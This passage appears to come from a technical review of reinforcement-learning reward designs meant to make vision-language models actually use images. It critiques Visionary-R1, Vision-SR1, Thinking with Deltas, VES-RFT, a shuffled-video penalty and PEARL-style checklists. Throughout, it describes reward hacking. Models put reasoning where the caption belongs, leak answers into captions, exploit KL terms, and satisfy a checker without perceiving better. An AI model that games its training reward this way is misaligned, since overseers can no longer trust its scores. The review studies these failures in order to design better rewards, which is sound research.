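Puzzles made from ordinary images also provide checkable answers without human labels. In *Puzzle Curriculum GRPO for Vision-Centric Reasoning*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) trained models to put an image's shuffled tiles back in order, identify the angle by which an image had been rotated, or pick out an image's missing patch from similar ones. The jigsaw reward is the share of tiles in the right place. A random arrangement places one tile correctly on average, whatever the size of the puzzle, so guessing scores an average of 0.25 with four tiles and 0.11 with nine.

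During training, a 72-billion-parameter model judged whether sampled reasoning supported the final answer. Under plain GRPO on jigsaws, this consistency rose and then fell, while the puzzle reward kept rising.

Jeddi and colleagues tried two changes. The first gives more weight to puzzles of medium difficulty, which slowed the fall in consistency. For puzzles with a single right answer, the weight is proportional to d(1 − d), where d is the share of right answers in the group, so it is zero when the rollouts are all right or all wrong. For jigsaws, d measures how many different arrangements the model proposed. The second change adds the reward from GRPO-CARE, in which a slowly updated copy of the model scores how well the reasoning supports the answer. Using both changes gave the highest consistency for most of the run.

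They report that higher consistency goes with better accuracy on other tasks, but their results are mixed. The jigsaw model trained with the GRPO-CARE reward alone beat the more consistent model trained with both changes on six of nine benchmarks. Consistency also fell towards the end of every run, and later checkpoints were often not the best. Consistency is therefore more useful as a warning to inspect earlier checkpoints than as a score for choosing between models.

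## Rewarding answers that depend on the image

Rewards for consistent reasoning do little to correct a model that misreads a diagram and then reasons soundly from its mistake. Correcting the misreading takes a reward that depends on the image. Researchers have tried making the model describe the image before it reasons, comparing its behaviour on the real image and an altered one, and asking it separate questions about what the image shows. Each method adds a new proxy for how well the model perceives images, so a trainer has to consider how the model could score well on it without perceiving them any better.

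### Describing the image first

*Visionary-R1* trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. The language part of the same model then acts as a reader and tries to answer the question from the caption alone. The reward for a rollout is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 × r_c

Here r_a is 1 if the final answer is right, r_f is 1 if the format is correct, and r_c is 1 if the reader gets the right answer from the caption.

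The untrained model and one trained with plain GRPO both averaged 53.8% over four benchmarks, while Visionary-R1 averaged 61.2%. A smaller experiment, with one training set of charts and one of everyday scenes, tested parts of the method separately. Plain GRPO averaged 53.5%, asking for a caption without rewarding it gave 57.4%, and the full method gave 59.5%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came with the caption format, without any reward for the caption's content.

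The full method was also sensitive to the KL penalty. With a fixed weight of 0.04, it scored 60.9% on MathVista, below the 62.6% for unrewarded captions. It reached 64.6% only when the weight started high and fell gradually to zero. With a fixed weight of 0.008, the model began to game the format by writing a short piece of reasoning where the caption belonged and leaving the reasoning section empty.

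*Visionary-R1* tries to block this by instructing the reader to reply "Hacking Sample", which earns no caption reward, if a caption contains answers, explanations or words such as "because". But a caption can give away the answer and still read as a description. For example, when the question is how many shipments in a plot had exactly 56 boxes, an honest caption lists all 11 values in the plot. A caption saying that no shipment had 56 boxes also describes the plot, but it gives the reader the answer.

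The incentive to put the answer in the caption depends on how much more accurate the model is than its reader. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly from the image, and the reader answers 40% correctly from honest captions. If the reader accepts the model's answer, including it in the caption raises the chance of the caption reward from 40% to 60%. A model that is only guessing gains nothing on average, because the reader's guesses would be right just as often. The incentive should therefore be strongest on problems that the model can solve but whose images are hard to describe in words.

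*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward mentioned earlier, in which a frozen copy of the model answers from the description. It calculates separate advantages for the description and the final answer and weights them equally. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The middle column shows results with the describe-first format but without the reward for the description.

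| Model | Plain GRPO | Description without reward | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1% | 47.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0% | – | 49.5% |

The description reward added 1.2 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger. The larger model's gain falls to 0.8 points without VisNumBench, a benchmark on which the model without the reward did unusually badly. The gains over the untrained models, 13.3 and 10.7 points, are a poor measure of improved perception. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.1% on HallusionBench, where random guessing on the yes/no questions would score about 50%, so badly formatted answers probably lowered its score.

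The instructions don't tell the model to keep the answer out of its description. They ask for one "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer", and a description that states the answer meets that request. Li and colleagues measure shortcuts by counting how often a model answers correctly when Gemini-2.5-flash can't recover the answer from the model's description. This measure doesn't count leaked answers as shortcuts, so a lower rate could mean better descriptions or more leaks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate averages 8.7% across the seven benchmarks both with and without the description reward.

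The ViLP benchmark is a better test. It pairs each question with images that fit the usual answer and images that contradict it. Scores depend on the final answer, so a model can't raise its score by leaking the answer. Vision-SR1 beat plain GRPO on ViLP by 1.3 points with the Qwen model and 1.1 with MiMo, which suggests a small but real improvement.

A trainer could make leaking less useful by giving the reader a question that the model hadn't seen when it wrote the description. In the shipping example, the reader might have to say how many shipments had more than 40 boxes. The reader could work this out from the full list of values but not from the statement about 56 boxes, so only the list would still earn the reward. This method requires at least two labelled questions per image, and longer descriptions, since the model would no longer know which details the reader needs.

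### Comparing the real image with an altered one

Another approach is to run the model on a damaged or missing image and reward it for behaving differently. *Thinking with Deltas* supports this approach partly with tests on blank images. The team trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and another with DAPO, then tested both on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | Real image | Black or white image | No image |
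|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

On MathVista, the DAPO model scored 3.5 points higher with blank images than with the real ones. The team concludes that outcome rewards produced "blind reasoners". But the comparison doesn't include the untrained model's score without images, so it can't show that training reduced the model's use of images.

One published example raises doubts about the test. A MathVista question uses a bar chart with eight values. Given a blank image instead, the DAPO model listed eight values in its reasoning, all matching those it read from the real chart. A model is very unlikely to invent eight correct values by chance, although the paper calls this a hallucination. The DAPO model may have memorised the question, or it may have been given the real image by mistake. The values could also have been added when Gemini-3-Pro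 shortened the transcripts for publication.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the geometry study by Ye and colleagues, in which a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41% to 11% when grey canvases replaced the test images. On questions from the same collection, the score of the GRPO model in *Thinking with Deltas* fell only from 40.2% to 37.8%. The models differed, and the wording of the questions may have too, but a trainer should still repeat the blank-image test before relying on these figures.

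The proposed remedy adds three terms to the GRPO objective. One copy of each training image has random patches masked, and another has visual noise. The model should respond differently to the masked copy and much the same to the noisy one:

objective = GRPO + 0.01 × KL(real, masked) − 0.01 × KL(real, noisy) − 0.05 × (entropy on masked + entropy on noisy)

The KL terms compare the model's token probabilities for two images, and entropy measures how uncertain the model is. The team added the entropy penalty because the model could otherwise exploit the KL terms by spreading its probability evenly over all tokens.

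With these terms, average accuracy over ten mathematical, scientific and medical benchmarks rose from 65.4% to 69.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 58.2% to 62.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Masking 60% of the patches worked best for mathematics, but 20% worked best for medicine, probably because heavier masking hides small lesions that a diagnosis depends on.

A model can increase the difference between its responses to the real and masked images by recognising the masked patches and writing something else, without looking more closely at the real image. The entropy penalty even favours a confident wrong answer on the masked image over an uncertain one. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 5 a probability of 10% when it sees the real image. If masking hides the relevant number, a model whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty might give each answer 50%. For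 that one token, the KL bonus and entropy penalty on the masked image add up to −0.031. If the model instead switches to 90% for 5, they add up to +0.001.

The higher accuracy on real images suggests that this training didn't ruin the models, but it doesn't show that they rely more on the image. The blank-image results cover only the GRPO and DAPO models. The obvious check would be to run the same test on the new model and measure its confidence when the evidence is hidden.

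In *VES-RFT*, Hou, Li and colleagues reward the model for the change an image makes to its confidence. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a dog. Without the image, the model gives yes and no equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit. With the image, it gives one answer a probability of 90%, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The drop of 0.53 bits measures how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty.

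*Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* acknowledges that a model can become more confident without becoming right, so the full reward adds a correctness score with equal weight. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects are present, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains were 5.6 and 3.1 points on blurred and partly covered images.

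A plain entropy difference can miss the cases that matter most, where the image reverses the model's answer. If the model is 90% sure of yes without the image and 90% sure of no with it, the entropy is 0.47 bits both times and the difference is zero. On a yes/no question, the model's probabilities are the same for every response in a group, so a bonus based on them alone would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The bonus can affect the update only if it also depends on the sampled answer, for example by counting only when that answer is right.

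For captions, the correctness score mainly subtracts points for naming objects that aren't in the image. A caption that names only one obvious object therefore gets full marks, and the keyword checks discussed earlier have the same weakness. According to the supplement, using the same checker in training and testing reduces reward hacking. But that checker can't detect when a model has learned merely to satisfy it, so the number of real objects a caption mentions has to be measured separately.

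### Penalising answers that survive a shuffled video

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, studied how such a reward changes a model over the course of training. The experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO and questions about videos, with the vision encoder frozen. For each question, the model answered once from the original video and once from the same frames in random order. The reward was

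r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 if the answer to the original video was right, f is 1 if the format was correct, and h is 1 if the answer was right and stayed the same after the shuffle. The penalty strength, λ, was 0, 1 or 2. The rewards for correctly formatted answers are as follows.

| Answer to the original video | After the shuffle | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
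| Right | Stays the same | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Xu tracked the models on 640 separate five-option questions about the order or progress of events. The main measure was the share of answers that stayed the same after the shuffle. Xu interprets unchanged answers as reliance on a shortcut. Without a penalty, this share was between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

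The penalty made the share settle lower, at 0.67 with λ = 1 and 0.48 with λ = 2. At λ = 1, the share rose to about 0.89 before falling. At λ = 2, it fell earlier but fluctuated more.

Xu also varied when the penalty began, by taking checkpoints from the unpenalised run and training each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. Starting before the sharp rise brought the share of unchanged answers down to 0.60. The share ended between 0.74 and 0.78 when the penalty started during the rise, and between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started afterwards. Xu concludes that the shortcut is much harder to remove after a critical window.

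The timing result is limited evidence that an early penalty prevents the shortcut. The late run started from a level about 0.15 higher than the early one, and 50 steps may have been too few for it to recover. The full run at λ = 1 also had its penalty in place before the rise, yet the share still climbed to 0.89 before it fell. With one run per condition, chance could explain the difference between the two early starts and part of the difference between early and late ones.

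Whether an unchanged answer is a shortcut depends on the question. A model may recognise from a single frame that a child is holding a cake, and shuffling the frames doesn't change that. Even when order matters, the shuffle may preserve it. If a question asks which of two events came first, and each appears in one frame, a random shuffle keeps their original order half the time, so a model that followed the order perfectly would give the same answer for half of the shuffled videos. The share of unchanged answers was already about 0.75 before the sharp rise, so most of what Xu measures was present from early in training.

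The rise could also come partly from better recognition, because a model that becomes surer of what the frames contain will change its answers less often when they move. Xu attributes unchanged answers to language habits or fixed visual cues, which need different remedies. A test without video, like the blind controls described earlier, would distinguish these two causes.

Accuracy fell along with the share of unchanged answers, from 82% to 61% and 55%. Xu argues that the penalty removed an inflated part of the score and left answers based on the video, because accuracy fell less than the share of unchanged answers. The results look less favourable when right and wrong answers are separated. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from Xu's other figures.

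| λ | Unchanged | Accuracy | Right and unchanged | Right and changed | Wrong and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% | 19% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% | 35% |

When λ increased from 0 to 2, the share of answers that changed after the frames were shuffled rose by 43 points. Answers that were right with the frames in order account for 13 of those points, and answers that were wrong account for the other 30. Most of the added sensitivity to the video therefore appeared in wrong answers.

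The reward encourages this because, at λ = 1, a right answer earns less than a wrong one if the model gives it again after the shuffle. On the test questions, the model trained without a penalty would average a reward of 0.06 under λ = 1, assuming correct formatting. A model that picked randomly among the five options, both before and after the shuffle, would average 0.24. A model could also earn the full reward without following the order of events, by answering correctly when the video runs smoothly and choosing another option when the frames jump about.

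A safer version would penalise an unchanged answer only when the alteration is known to change the right answer. For example, a trainer could reverse a clip of someone opening a box, ask whether the person is opening or closing it, and reward the model only if it gets both versions right. Like the constructed scenes in the section on changing the questions, this method needs a label for each version. It would not penalise the model for keeping its answer to a question that a single frame can answer.

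Xu presents the work as a case study of one model and one penalty, and only the unpenalised condition had a second seed. The exact step at which the rise begins and the size of each effect may therefore not carry over to other models, but the drop in accuracy is still large enough to matter. Anyone who adds such a penalty should track right and wrong answers separately, because a falling share of unchanged answers can look like success while the model gets worse.

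### Asking separate questions about the image

Perception checklists ask a model directly about visible facts, so they don't need altered images. One such method, PEARL, scores a model on short questions about the evidence in an image, then uses the scores both to train perception and to guide the updates to the reasoning. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) describes this earlier method and extends the idea by sending the perception reward to only one part of the network.

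Ordinary GRPO gives every part of the model the same advantage, so an arithmetic mistake by the language model penalises the vision encoder even when the encoder represented the diagram well. A lucky guess likewise reinforces a poor representation. Cho and colleagues train the encoder on the checklist alone, while the language model and the projector that connects it to the encoder still learn from the final answer.

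The training problems came from Geometry3K. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 6,628 checklist questions for 1,949 of them, such as what length the diagram gives for side AB. Its instructions ruled out questions that the problem text already answers, that need calculation, or that are unrelated to the solution. The yes/no questions are split almost evenly between the two answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the same one.

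For each problem, the model answers the whole checklist 12 times. Each set of answers counts as good perception if more than 70% are right and as bad perception otherwise. The size of the reward depends on how strongly the score supports that verdict. The program starts by assuming that every true accuracy is equally likely, then uses the score to calculate the probability p* that the true accuracy is above 70%. The reward is |2p* − 1| for good perception and −|2p* − 1| for bad perception. For a checklist of four questions, the rewards are as follows.

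| Right answers out of four | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.94 |
| 2 | −0.67 |
| 3 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.66 |

Three right answers out of four earn almost no reward, because such a short checklist gives little evidence of whether the true accuracy is above or below 70%. The program then compares the 12 rewards with each other, as in GRPO, and sets an advantage to zero if its sign disagrees with the verdict. It also gives more weight to problems that have both right and wrong final answers.

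The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.2% after plain GRPO and 33.6% before training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0%, compared with 42.0% and 40.9%. Keeping the updates separate seems to matter, since the smaller model averaged 34.0%, less than with plain GRPO, when all of its parts were trained on both the checklist and the final answers. The checklist answers are only a few words long, so training the language model on them may have weakened its longer reasoning.

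This design is harder to exploit than a caption reward. The encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so it can't write the answer anywhere or learn to reply "yes" to a certain wording. It could still learn regularities in the dataset and, for instance, represent angles as right angles because many of them are. Giving the trained model the checklist questions without the diagrams would show how many it can answer from such regularities and the wording.

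Cho and colleagues tested perception on problems held out from training. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 943 checklist questions 12 times each and got 7,084 of the 11,316 responses right, or 62.6%. The best of the other methods they tracked got 61.1%. The gain of 1.5 percentage points is small, but this test comes closer to measuring perception than a benchmark score does, since it doesn't depend on solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna's checklist may mark a correct reading of the diagram as wrong, so errors in the checklist could hide part of the gain or add to it.

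The separate updates protect only the encoder from answers that are right by luck, so a trainer would still need questions that are hard to guess or a way to check the reasoning.

There is also little evidence yet that the encoder improved on anything other than diagrams. On two benchmarks that include ordinary photographs, the 3-billion-parameter model beat plain GRPO by about half a percentage point each, or roughly six more right answers out of 1,145 and five out of 1,013. The natural next experiment would be to write checklists for photographs, but a model would have to work out far more of the labels from the image itself, whereas a geometry diagram has many of them printed beside the lines.
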